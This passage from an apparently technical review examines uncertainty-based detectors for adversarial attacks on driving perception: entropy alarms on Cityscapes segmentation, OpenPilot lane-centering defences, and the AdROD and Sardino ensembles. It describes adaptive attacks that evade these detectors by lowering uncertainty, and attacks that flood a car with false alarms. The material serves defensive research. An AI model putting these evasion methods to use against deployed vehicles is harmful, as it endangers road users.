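Some of the missed attacks on transformers may therefore have been fairly harmless. But these tests count every attacked image as one the detector should flag, whether the attack erased a pedestrian or only roughened the edge of a building. The share of wrong pixels is not a reliable measure of danger either, because a distant pedestrian covers very few pixels. Judging how dangerous the missed attacks are would require checking which objects disappeared from the images the detector passed.

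The best detector also depended on the network. On the transformers, the logistic regression clearly outperformed the detectors trained only on clean images. On DDRNet, those detectors did better, which suggests that the one attack used to train the regression did not represent the others well. A manufacturer that switched networks would have to repeat the whole comparison with attacked images.

### The 89.36% average

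Maag and colleagues summarise their results as an average detection accuracy of 89.36% over the attacks and networks. Accuracy here is the share of images that the detector classifies correctly, clean and attacked together. If a test contains equal numbers of both, it is

accuracy = ½ · D + ½ · (1 − F)

where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 89.36% then means that D exceeds F by 78.72 percentage points, and many different alarms meet that description:

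| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per hour at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78.8% | 36 |
| 5% | 83.7% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 88.7% | 3,600 |
| 20% | 98.7% | 7,200 |

All four rows have the same accuracy, but a driver would experience them very differently. The accuracy figure gives clean and adversarial images equal weight, even though nearly all images on the road are clean.

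The accuracy for each case is also the highest that the researchers got from 40 thresholds. With hundreds of images, luck probably adds little to this figure, but choosing the threshold this way uses information that a car would not have. A weak single-step attack and a stronger attack may need different thresholds, but the car's software has to use the same one for both because it does not know which attack is coming, if any.

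Choosing the best threshold also hides complete failures, because a detector that cannot tell attacked images from clean ones can still reach 50% by flagging nothing. An average of 89.36% is possible even if the detector fails this way in one case in five, provided it reaches about 99% in the other four. The average therefore cannot show how poorly the detector performs on the attacks it handles worst, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

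More than half of the 22 attacks are variants of the fast gradient sign method, and none is a patch. The average would rise if more large-budget single-step attacks were included and fall if more untargeted iterative ones were.

The studies also report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, which is a much better basis for judging an alarm, but 5% of 500 clean images is only 25. If the images were independent, the true rate for a threshold set this way could plausibly be about 3% to 7%, or roughly 1,200 to 2,500 false alarms an hour. Checking a stricter threshold would take many more clean images.

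The false alarms are likely to come from images that are hard to segment. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) measured how well entropy separates wrongly labelled pixels from correct ones on unattacked Cityscapes images. For one network, entropy had an AUROC of 0.934, higher than the variation ratio or the margin. Entropy is a good guide to ordinary mistakes, so an entropy threshold could also flag an unattacked street scene full of small, half-hidden objects.

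### A detector assumed to be secret

In both studies, the attacker may know everything about the segmentation network, but the researchers assume that the detector stays private. The wording in the 2023 study is slightly broader and covers a detector that is either secret or not attacked.

Keeping the threshold secret does little to protect a detector that uses only mean entropy. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the mean entropy of any image exactly, and can make a good guess at the threshold by running the network on public street scenes to see which values are normal. There is only slightly more to keep secret with the logistic regression, which consists of 22 weights and a constant. An attacker could also use Maag and Fischer's published code to train a similar detector.

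The assumption of secrecy also fits poorly with most of these attacks, because someone who can alter pixels inside the car may well be able to read the detector's software too. Secrecy is more plausible when the attacker is an outsider using a printed patch, but the larger study did not test patches.

The reported results measure how the detectors perform against attackers who don't try to evade them. Even under these conditions, which favour the detectors, the untargeted iterative attack evaded them as a side effect of making the network as wrong as possible.

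### Later detectors

Work from 2026 has not yet provided a stronger test of entropy thresholds on Cityscapes. The closest follow-up measures activity inside the network instead of uncertainty in its output. Qaseem, Kamal and Aman (2026), in *EGRNet*, built a very small segmentation network with 0.46 million parameters and added an alarm to it. The alarm takes the outputs of one inner layer and computes their norm A, the square root of the sum of their squares. It sounds if

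|A − μ| > 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of A on clean training images. This rule is two-sided, so it can respond to unusually weak activity as well as unusually strong activity. The norm discards a lot of information, however. Two outputs of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5, and so do outputs of 5 and 0.

If A followed a bell curve on clean images, 4.6% of its values would fall outside the limits, giving about 1,640 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. For other distributions, the share could reach 25%. Taking μ and σ from the training images may cause more false alarms. Qaseem and colleagues tested the alarm on nine kinds of attack, including a patch, and describe the network as resilient to them. They acknowledge that better threshold tuning and uncertainty modelling could reduce false alarms.

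Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, show that a single-step attack can severely degrade a segmentation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.02 reduced the average overlap with the reference labels from 1.00 to 0.48, and a budget of 0.10 reduced it to 0.10. An attack this damaging is a reason to use a detector, but the study reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for its own detector. The validation accuracy of its classifiers jumps between 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 from one training round to the next, which suggests a very small validation set.

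The network's output may not be the best place to look for signs of an attack. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust ran a network that finds ships in satellite images on a small computer of the kind used in autonomous machines. They gave a detector statistics of the image itself, such as edge density and fine texture, along with the network's probabilities and running times, and the computer's temperature, memory use and power consumption. The image statistics helped the detector most. The information about the network helped with some attacks, and the hardware readings were mostly noise.

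That result may not carry over to street scenes. Several of the "attacks" were blur, random noise or inverted brightness, which alter image statistics in obvious ways. A detector that responds to such changes might also react to rain on the lens. Still, the result suggests that developers should compare an entropy alarm with simple image measurements before relying on the alarm.

### Still images and moving cars

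Every Cityscapes image in these tests is a separate photograph, so the results cannot show how false alarms would be spread over a drive. A 5% false alarm rate could mean a brief alarm every two seconds, which would make the alarm unusable everywhere. It could also mean three minutes of continuous alarm in an hour of driving, all on one difficult street, which might be tolerable if the car could drive cautiously there.

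An attacker working on still images also has unlimited time. An iterative attack with 20 steps has to run the network forwards and backwards 20 times for each image. On live video at 10 frames a second, the attacker would have a tenth of a second to do this for each frame, and would also need the correct labels or a good substitute for them. The attacker can prepare universal noise beforehand, so the two attacks that use it are probably the most realistic of the 22 for someone with access to a car's image stream. Detectors did well when the noise deleted pedestrians, and less well when it replaced the whole scene.

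The tests also don't show whether an attack keeps working as the car moves. A fixed pattern might work on one frame and fail on the next, which would make the labels flicker and give a detector another clue. *AD²* addresses a small part of this problem with pairs of consecutive frames from a driving simulator. Its test set includes pairs in which both frames are clean, both are attacked, or an attack starts or stops between them. The frames in a pair are only a twentieth of a second apart, and successive pairs are a second apart, so the pairs capture the start of an attack but not how it develops.

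## Tests on lane keeping and object detection

Software can use uncertainty not only to trigger an alarm but also to steer more carefully or to restore an object that the detector has lost. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of careful steering on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that uses a camera to keep a car in its lane. The researchers attacked the system with a patch on the road that looks like dirt to a human driver. Such a patch can push the car out of its lane within a second, which on a highway means a sideways shift of more than 0.735 metres.

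OpenPilot's network predicts the left lane line, the right lane line and a path, with a confidence for each line. The planner averages all three, using the confidences as weights. Confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply when the car approached the patch. It stayed fairly stable on clean road and under noise that did not affect the steering, so a threshold on confidence would have caught this attack.

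OpenPilot's planner already took confidence in the lane lines into account. When that confidence fell, the planner relied more on the predicted path, which helped the attacker because the adversarial patch had bent that path too.

### A planner that narrows the lane

Jiao and colleagues had found in earlier work that the confidence reveals the attack but does not measure how large the error is. They therefore use it only as a trigger. If l and r are the confidences of the left and right lines, the combined confidence is

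c = l + r − l · r

and the defence starts when c falls below a threshold. With l = r = 0.5, c is 0.75. With l = 0.9 and r = 0.1, it is 0.91, so an attack that disrupts only one line might not start the defence.

A second network then estimates the lane lines with Monte Carlo dropout, running 20 times per image and processing about 20 images a second. For each of 192 points along the lines, the software adds the variance between runs to the variance the network predicts. It moves each line inwards by one standard deviation. If a point on the left line is 1.8 metres from the car's centre line and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the planner treats the line as 1.5 metres away. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two shifted lines usually meet ahead of the car and enclose a triangle.

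The planner draws a cautious path through this triangle, giving less weight to the more uncertain side, and mixes it with OpenPilot's own path:

path = (1 − c) · cautious path + c · original path

At c = 0.3, the cautious path gets 70% of the weight. The software also reuses the most confident output from the last seven frames (0.35 seconds) and brakes towards a minimum speed.

In a driving simulator at 20 metres a second, the original system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways under attack, enough to leave the lane. With the defence, the drift was 0.1 to 0.4 metres. The reduction varied with the patch's position and with how much of it the attacker could alter:

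| Share of patch pixels altered | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |

The defence helped least against the nearest patch, perhaps because the car had less time to slow down. Braking does not explain the whole benefit, because the defence also reduced the maximum drift by about 67%, from more than 1.5 metres, in a separate test on recorded highway images where the speed was fixed.

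Jiao and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often worn markings or rain would make the car brake. They also did not design their patch to keep confidence high. An attack that kept confidence high would avoid triggering the defence. If the defence started anyway, its rule of reusing the most confident recent output could select the attacked frame.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes shaped objects, placed on private property, that let sunlight through in bright strips resembling lane markings. The strips made a real car running OpenPilot on a Comma 3X leave its lane. A network might well be confident about a strip that looks like a painted line, but the attack's effect on uncertainty remains to be tested.

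### How much braking and steering can prevent

Caution helps only if the car or driver can still avoid the accident. Chen, Xiao and colleagues studied this in simulation with a newer version of OpenPilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). They imitated the effect of patches by changing the network's outputs, making the car ahead seem farther away or the lane seem to curve differently. Without any intervention, every attacked run ended in an accident. The car also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly.

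| Response | Accidents prevented, false distance | Accidents prevented, false curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the attacked data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking using an independent sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53% |

An independent sensor completely solved the distance problem but barely helped when the attack affected steering. Cars left the lane too quickly for most of these responses to work. Drivers who reacted after one second prevented 77.5% of the steering accidents, so a warning while the car is still approaching the patch could be valuable even if it gives the driver only an extra second or two.

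Two sensible responses can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues combined both attacks, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and limits on the control commands reduced this to between 50% and 52%, mainly because the braking overrode the driver's steering. Switching to a fallback can also replace one kind of accident with another. Chen and colleagues tested a learned controller that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Under the distance attack, it prevented nearly all forward collisions, but in 66% of runs the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

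### Flagging a sign for someone else to read

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) runs many small classifiers on each detected traffic sign and measures what share of them output the majority label. If 13 of 20 output "stop", the agreement is 65%. When agreement falls below a chosen threshold, a human operator decides what the sign is.

This defense stopped 96.3% of single-step pixel attacks and 88.2% of patches on German traffic signs, at a false-positive rate of about 2%. These figures hold only if the operator never makes a mistake. The patches fooled an undefended network on only 33.1% of images, so many of those stopped may have been harmless.

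An attacker who obtained the classifiers in use could still fool the system 52% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and 37% of the time at a rate of 5.2%. Song and colleagues therefore replace the classifiers for every frame. They train a hypernetwork, which turns random numbers into the weights of other networks. It produces 100 small classifiers in about 10 milliseconds on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer suited to vehicles.

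On busy roads in Singapore, the system averaged 33.0 milliseconds per frame with a camera running at 30 frames a second. Those drives tested its speed but did not test its resistance to attack. No operator can read a sign in 33 milliseconds, so a moving car would have to wait for the operator's answer or act without it.

### Ten detectors instead of one

AdROD, whose team includes two of the same researchers, is designed to recover the detection of a patched stop sign without outside help. Confidence alone is not enough to do this, because it does not always separate patched signs from false detections. In tests on stop signs in general photographs, Wu and colleagues found that high-confidence boxes were rarely false, but boxes with confidence between 0.3 and 0.5 could be either.

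Their solution is to create ten different detectors for every frame and see where they disagree. Generating all the weights of a modern detector would need a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, so AdROD starts from a trained YOLO detector and generates only small changes to it. For a layer with weights Θ, the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA

where B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same size as Θ. Wu and colleagues use matrices of rank 4, which reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

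Each detector also receives its own scrambled version of the image. The software divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, using a different order for each colour channel. The same random numbers determine a detector's weights and its scrambling, and each detector is trained on images scrambled in its own way. A patch optimised for one detector therefore reaches the others in a different form. Training uses only clean images, so the defence does not depend on examples of known attacks.

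### Choosing which low-confidence boxes to keep

YOLO gives each candidate position in the image an objectness score, which is the estimated likelihood that any object is there. The detection confidence is this score multiplied by the highest class score. AdROD computes the variance of the objectness score across its ten detectors.

Suppose a patch hides a sign from five of ten detectors, so that five give an objectness score of 0.9 and five give 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. If a shadow that resembles a sign gets 0.4 from all ten detectors, the mean is similar but the variance is 0. In the tests, attacked signs tended to have a higher variance than false detections because the patch did not suppress all detectors equally.

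The software keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. Among the rest, it considers only those at the ten positions in the frame with the highest variance. It then removes overlapping boxes and any with a confidence below 0.3. Finally, it merges the result with the output of the original YOLO detector, which works on the unscrambled image and places boxes more accurately.

Every frame has ten most disputed positions, whether or not anyone has attacked it, so this rule does not work as an alarm. If a clean frame contains a disputed false object, AdROD may add that object to the car's view of the road. Such errors show up as lower detection accuracy instead of a false-alarm rate.

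Wu and colleagues measure this accuracy with mAP50, which combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct, averaged over object classes. A box is correct if its label is right and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect detector scores 1. Attack success is the share of images in which the detector misses the sign, mislabels it or places its box badly.

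| Version | Attack success | mAP50 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| YOLO with scrambled images, no retraining | 0.834 | 0.132 |
| Different weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Scrambled images only, with training | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Both, keeping every detection | 0.195 | 0.424 |
| Both, with uncertainty-aware selection | 0.195 | 0.541 |

The varied detectors cause the large fall in attack success. Selection by uncertainty does not reduce attack success further, but it recovers most of the accuracy lost by accepting every box that any detector reports. Some of that recovery comes from merging in the original detector's boxes rather than from the variance score.

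The same method also worked on objects other than signs. The table compares it with a YOLO detector trained on examples of attacked stop signs:

| Attacked object | Undefended | Trained on attacked stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.728 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Person, square patch | 0.587 | 0.646 | 0.088 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 0.729 | 0.483 | 0.202 |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 0.913 | 0.614 | 0.247 |

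Training on known attacks protected stop signs just as well and added no computing time, but it protected people, traffic lights and cars much less well. All of these patches were added digitally to still images. The images of stop signs and people came from a general photo collection, while Wu and colleagues photographed the traffic lights and cars themselves.

AdROD deals only with attacks that hide real objects. If a false sign fools some of the detectors, they will disagree about it too. AdROD treats disagreement as a reason to keep the box, but in this case the box should be removed.

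### What an ensemble costs in a car

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, undefended YOLO processes 66.9 frames a second, and AdROD with ten detectors processes 5.4. A car travelling at 40 km/h moves 17 centimetres between frames with undefended YOLO and 2.1 metres with AdROD. Most of AdROD's processing time goes to running the ten detectors, and little to generating their weights or scrambling the images, so a faster method of generating the detectors would not help much.

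Using more than ten detectors reduced attack success only slightly further, while computing time kept growing almost in proportion to their number. A faster computer would shorten these times, but a manufacturer might want to use the extra capacity for a larger detector or more cameras.

Ensembles run much faster and need far fewer parameters when their members share part of the network. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, compared such ensembles on Cityscapes street scenes, using a detector whose final stage, the decoder, searches image features for objects. Five separately trained decoders took 53.4 milliseconds, five times as long as one, and increased the whole model's parameters by 107%. Giving a single decoder five sets of search queries in parallel took 18.4 milliseconds and added only 0.7% to the parameters. When combined with dropout, the parallel queries scored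 higher than the five decoders on the main measure of uncertainty quality (21.4 against 19.3).

These times are for the decoder alone on a workstation graphics card, so they are a poor guide to speed in a car. The tests also included no attacks. As in Smith and Gal's dropout test, all the predictions start from the same image features, which a patch may already have distorted. AdROD's detectors need a lot of computation partly because they share so little.

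### Waiting for an object to disappear

AdROD has a second mode that avoids running ten detectors all the time. Normally, only the original YOLO detector runs, along with a tracker that predicts each object's next position and size. Objects usually shrink or slide out of view before they disappear, but a patched sign often vanishes suddenly once the car comes within the patch's effective range.

If an object disappears suddenly, the software puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If YOLO does not detect it again within three frames, the software starts generating detectors one at a time. It accepts only boxes that match the predicted position, and it stops once it has recovered every missing object. If it cannot recover an object for some time, it issues a warning and switches off the extra detectors.

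With no attack, this mode takes 1.03 times as long as YOLO alone. Under attack, it averaged 5.08 times as long, or 13.9 frames a second, which implies that about three or four detectors were usually enough. Wu and colleagues point out that this average meets a common target of 100 milliseconds per frame. But the mode is slowest when the attack hides the sign from every detector, because all ten then run and take about 13 times as long as YOLO alone.

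The three-frame wait balances attack success against unnecessary starts of the ensemble. In an outdoor test, average attack success was 0.033 with a one-frame wait, 0.058 with three frames and 0.079 with five. With the one-frame wait, however, nearly every brief detector error started the ensemble. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the three-frame rule starts the ensemble in ordinary driving. A false start uses computing time but does not by itself make the car brake, so it is much less harmful than a false alarm that triggers a stop.

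This mode cannot recover an object that YOLO never detected. A patched sign that comes into view around a bend, or from behind a lorry, may already be within the patch's effective range, leaving the tracker with no earlier detection to follow. Wu and colleagues suggest running the full ensemble periodically as a fallback. At 5.4 frames a second, each full check takes about 185 milliseconds, so one check per second would use nearly a fifth of the computer's time, and a car at 40 km/h would travel 11 metres between checks.

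A car may be able to resist attacks on signs it has already detected by remembering them, as some cars on sale do. Wang and colleagues calculated that some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeed at most 6.6% of the time against such a system, even if the attacker knows the recognition model. Remembering signs takes much less computation than running an ensemble, but storing a position does not work for a pedestrian who keeps walking.

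### On the road and in the simulator

In the outdoor test, where the printed patch had hidden the sign from undefended YOLO at close range, attack success averaged 0.025 with the ensemble always on and 0.058 in the on-demand mode. The defence did much less well in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where a car approached at 20 km/h with a different, wide-angle camera:

| Patch optimised at | Undefended | Ensemble always on | On-demand mode |
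|---|---|---|---|
| Low image resolution | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| High image resolution | 0.759 | 0.310 | 0.345 |

The attack still succeeded in roughly a fifth to a third of frames. These rates match whole-number counts out of 32 and 29 frames, so the samples may have been that small. They are still a better guide to results on an unfamiliar camera than those from the researchers' own outdoor set-up.

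A car can lose a third of the frames and still stop at a stop sign. In the simulator, the car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. With the ensemble always on, it missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h. In on-demand mode, it missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track.

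The main simulator runs assumed 20 perception updates a second, far more than the full ensemble achieved on the Jetson, so Wu and colleagues repeated them at lower rates. At 40 km/h, the full ensemble still missed no stops, while the on-demand mode missed more stops at 5 to 10 updates a second. The results cover a single traffic situation, and faster roads would allow less delay.

### Attackers who know about the ensemble

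Wu and colleagues also gave the attacker access to parts of the defence: the original YOLO detector, previously generated detectors, the hypernetwork itself, or all of these, but never the random numbers for the current frame. In each case, they optimised a patch against YOLO together with either two or ten generated detectors.

| Attacker's knowledge | Success, patch tuned on 2 detectors | Success, patch tuned on 10 detectors |
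|---|---|---|
| Previously generated detectors | 0.241 | 0.184 |
| Hypernetwork | 0.257 | 0.153 |
| Both | 0.245 | 0.169 |

An attacker who knew only the original YOLO had a success rate of 0.195, and knowing more raised this to 0.257 at most. The optimisation probably failed to find the best patches, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Tuning the patch on ten detectors produced a weaker attack than knowing nothing about the defence, even though an attacker can always ignore extra information. With those patches, success on undefended YOLO also fell from 0.728 to between 0.222 and 0.326, although hiding the sign from YOLO was part of their objective.

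Another attack added a penalty for disagreement, so that the patch would hide the sign and keep the variance low. It was less successful against AdROD than the same attack without the penalty. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict. They may be right, but the attack used only two detectors to estimate the variance across ten, and the result depends on how well the optimisation worked.

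### When the planner uses the uncertainty

A planner can act directly on a recovered sign, whereas an uncertainty score only indicates a need for caution. The score can still be useful if it is accurate. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers to cover 150 metres of straight road quickly without hitting anyone, and sometimes hid other vehicles from them. Drivers that received a signal identifying the hidden vehicles adapted to each situation and usually finished faster than those that received no signal, which became defensive in general.

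The uncertainty signal in that experiment was always correct. If an attacker keeps the uncertainty low, a planner that has learned to rely on it may drive faster than one that is always a little cautious. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) found that passing uncertainty to the planner helped in complex simulated traffic, but warned that such planners may be sensitive to inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

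A car that reacted to every uncertain object would slow down too often. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes simulating possible actions to see whether resolving an uncertainty would lead to a better decision. If a distant shape behind a fence might be either a post or a person, the car could continue normally as long as its route is the same in both cases. This should reduce unnecessary braking, but the method can only assess uncertainties that the system registers, so it would miss a sign hidden so well that no detector reports it.

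## Attacks that also lower the uncertainty

Most of the attackers in the tests on street scenes and traffic signs tried only to make the perception network wrong. An adaptive attacker also wants the alarm to stay silent, and so looks for an altered image x̃ that meets three conditions at once:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε, the label of x̃ is wrong, and s(x̃) ≤ τ

An attacker can in principle lower the score s as well as change the label, because the software computes both from the same pixels. To find the pixel changes that reduce s, the attacker can use the same kind of calculation that finds those favouring a wrong label. A street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels contains nearly 1.6 million colour values, and the alarm constrains only one number computed from them.

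This does not prove that a suitable image always exists. If every wrongly labelled image within the budget ε had a high score, the alarm would flag all of them.

The attacker's aims of changing the label and lowering the uncertainty hardly conflict when uncertainty is measured by entropy or confidence, because a network that gives a wrong label very high probability also has low entropy. Scores that measure the distance between an image's features and the centre of the nearest class have the same weakness, because moving the features towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the label and shortens the distance. Disagreement between dropout runs or ensemble members is harder to reduce. It tends to rise while the label is changing and to fall only once the runs or members predict the same wrong class, so the attacker usually has to alter the image more.

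### How the dropout detector fell

The dropout detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 caught 96% of two simple kinds of attack on handwritten digits, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, published the same year, Carlini and Wagner first tested it against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector. It still caught 75% of the altered digits and 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

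Their first adaptive attack failed too, because the detector caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, the defence would have seemed fairly robust. Instead they looked into why the attack had failed, changed its objective, and got past both the network and the detector in 98% of cases.

Lowering the uncertainty as well required larger changes to the image. On digits, the average change, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, grew from 2.05 to 3.68, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold but remained invisible. Of the ten detectors they examined, Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one they had not completely broken.

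Feinman and colleagues' other score, density, did worse on photographs. With the stronger attack, the altered image scored as more typical of its class than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. Density worked on digits until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack whose images scored as more typical than half of the training images. An attacker who aims for the middle of the range for clean images would also evade a two-sided alarm, which flags unusually low uncertainty as well as high.

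### Dropout, ensembles and distance scores

Later studies extended these results to most of the scores in common use. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, lowered the uncertainty of dropout networks, ensembles and a distance-based method on CIFAR-10. They did not need to change the label, which made the task easier. They also added photographs of unfamiliar classes and lowered the uncertainty of those. Under the strongest attacks, the networks rejected familiar photographs before unfamiliar ones.

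They also attacked a segmentation network on general photographs. Attacks aimed directly at the uncertainty barely lowered it along the edges of objects, where it is naturally high. Making the network label the entire image as background removed those edges from its output, and uncertainty fell at every pixel. In a street scene, the equivalent would be an empty road. They showed this on only two images, but it fits the Cityscapes tests, in which untargeted attacks merged the scene into a few large regions with low uncertainty.

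An attacker can also corrupt the uncertainty without changing any predictions. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered networks' confidence in their correct answers and raised it in their wrong ones. In one example, a network labeled a pair of binoculars as a tank with more confidence than it labeled a real tank. After an attack with full access to that network, nearly all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong, while overall accuracy stayed at 77.7%.

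Monitoring only the accuracy of such a network would not reveal the attack. The attacker needs to know which of the network's answers are right, but a person standing beside the road can usually tell whether there is a pedestrian on it. The attack could then lead a car to rely on an existing mistake that it would otherwise treat with caution.

The two studies reached different conclusions about ensembles. Ledda and colleagues found them the easiest to manipulate. After the attack, the variance between five networks was about a hundredth of that left in a dropout network. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles harder to attack than single networks, and larger ensembles harder still. The studies used different photographs, methods and measures. Ledda and colleagues measured how far the uncertainty fell, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured how much the attack weakened the uncertainty score's ability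 to separate right answers from wrong ones. The attacks did serious damage in both studies, so neither result supports relying on an ensemble alone.

### Attacks that need no adaptation

Some attacks evade an uncertainty threshold without being designed to. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of Bayesian neural network (networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights), including Monte Carlo dropout. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. An ideal detector scores 87.5% on this measure, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%.

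On CIFAR-10, dropout scored 77.0% against a single-step attack. Against an iterative attack aimed only at the label, it scored 22.9%, so the network was mostly rejecting clean images. When the attack also lowered the uncertainty, the score fell only a little further, to 19.7%.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method that is practical only for small networks, performed best. Under the combined attack, it still scored 60% on digits but only 41% on pictures of clothing.

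Feng and colleagues also re-examined the cats-and-dogs experiment in which Smith and Gal reported an AUROC of 0.728 for mutual information. They found that the code cropped the noisy images wrongly, let statistics leak between test images, and applied softmax twice, an error that can weaken an attack. After they corrected these errors, detection was no better than chance and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. Smith and Gal's figures are therefore poor evidence for a dropout alarm, even against attackers who don't try to evade it.

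Newer models have similar problems. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that three standard attacks on CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions, lowered both accuracy and uncertainty on most of 16 datasets. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) aimed attacks directly at alarms based on confidence, energy (a related score) and distance. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, these alarms caught fewer than 3% of attacks on all three of the study's general image sets, compared with the 5% that an alarm going off at random would catch.

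### Flooding a car with alarms

Some attackers may instead want to raise the uncertainty on harmless scenes until the car can no longer use its alarm. This seems to be the easier task. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that raising the entropy on ordinary digit images was less difficult than lowering it on unfamiliar ones. An attacker who only wants to raise uncertainty does not have to produce a particular wrong answer, and because networks are typically least certain between two classes, the attack can succeed before the label changes.

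A car that slows down whenever it is unsure would let such an attacker control its speed. Suppose a poster raises the uncertainty above τ from 60 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds and, at 10 frames a second, flags all 36 frames, so requiring three flagged frames in a row would not help. Other cars with the same software would probably slow down at the same place, and unnecessary braking has already contributed to collisions on public roads. The lane-keeping defence that Jiao and colleagues tested also brakes when confidence falls, so a pattern on the road might slow that car without changing its path.

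The obvious remedies weaken the alarm. If developers raise τ to stop the false alarms, more real attacks will go undetected. If the car learns to ignore alarms at that location, the attacker has created a place where the alarm no longer works.

The difficulty of flooding also depends on how the software combines the uncertainty of individual pixels. In the earlier example, where ordinary pixels had an entropy of 0.1, a patch covering 1% of the image cannot raise the mean above 0.109, even if entropy reaches its maximum of 1 throughout the patch. In that case, the highest-window score would jump to 1. An attacker can therefore easily set off the alarm when the score is sensitive enough to reveal a small hostile patch.

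### Secrecy, randomness and the limits of a printed patch

Keeping the detector secret makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different parts of the digit data and gave the attacker only one of them. Images designed for that network fooled the other in 90% of cases, and in 98% when the average change to the images was 15% larger. The attacker knew the design of the defence and had similar training data. An outsider may not have this much information, but it is realistic for someone who owns the same model of car.

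Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked when they could see only the target network's labels. They developed the attack on other networks of the same design as the target, a ResNet-50. Averaged over all thresholds, the error rate among the answers that the ResNet-50 accepted rose from 7.0% to 45.7%. Attacks developed on networks with different designs did less damage when tested on an ensemble of ResNet-50s, but still raised the error rate from 6.4% to 29.1%.

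Detectors that use randomness have been harder to fool. An attacker who does not know which parts of a network will be switched off has to find an image that works against most of the possible combinations. This made the dropout detector almost as hard to attack with full knowledge as an unknown network, and Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for further work. Informed attackers also succeeded at most 25.7% of the time against AdROD, which generates new detectors for every frame. However, randomness can make a defence look strong when the attack used to test it was weak, and the later results on dropout suggest that it offers little protection by itself.

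Physical limits are another reason for caution about laboratory results. A printed patch has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, and its pattern cannot adapt to each frame. Keeping the uncertainty low throughout the approach makes this harder. But even a patch of 72 by 72 pixels contains more than 15,000 colour values, which still gives the attacker plenty of freedom in designing it. These physical limits do not protect against falsified messages, because the sender can choose the numbers directly.

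### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, so that the network learns to resist small changes. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined whether this also protects the uncertainty. For a simplified case with two classes, they derive the probability α that such a network learns to give the likelier class:

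α = z − β(2z − 1)

Here z is the true probability of that class and β is the strength of the attack during training. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, α is 0.82, and the entropy of a clean image rises from 0.47 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker then has to lower the entropy from a higher starting point, but the network is also less certain about clean images.

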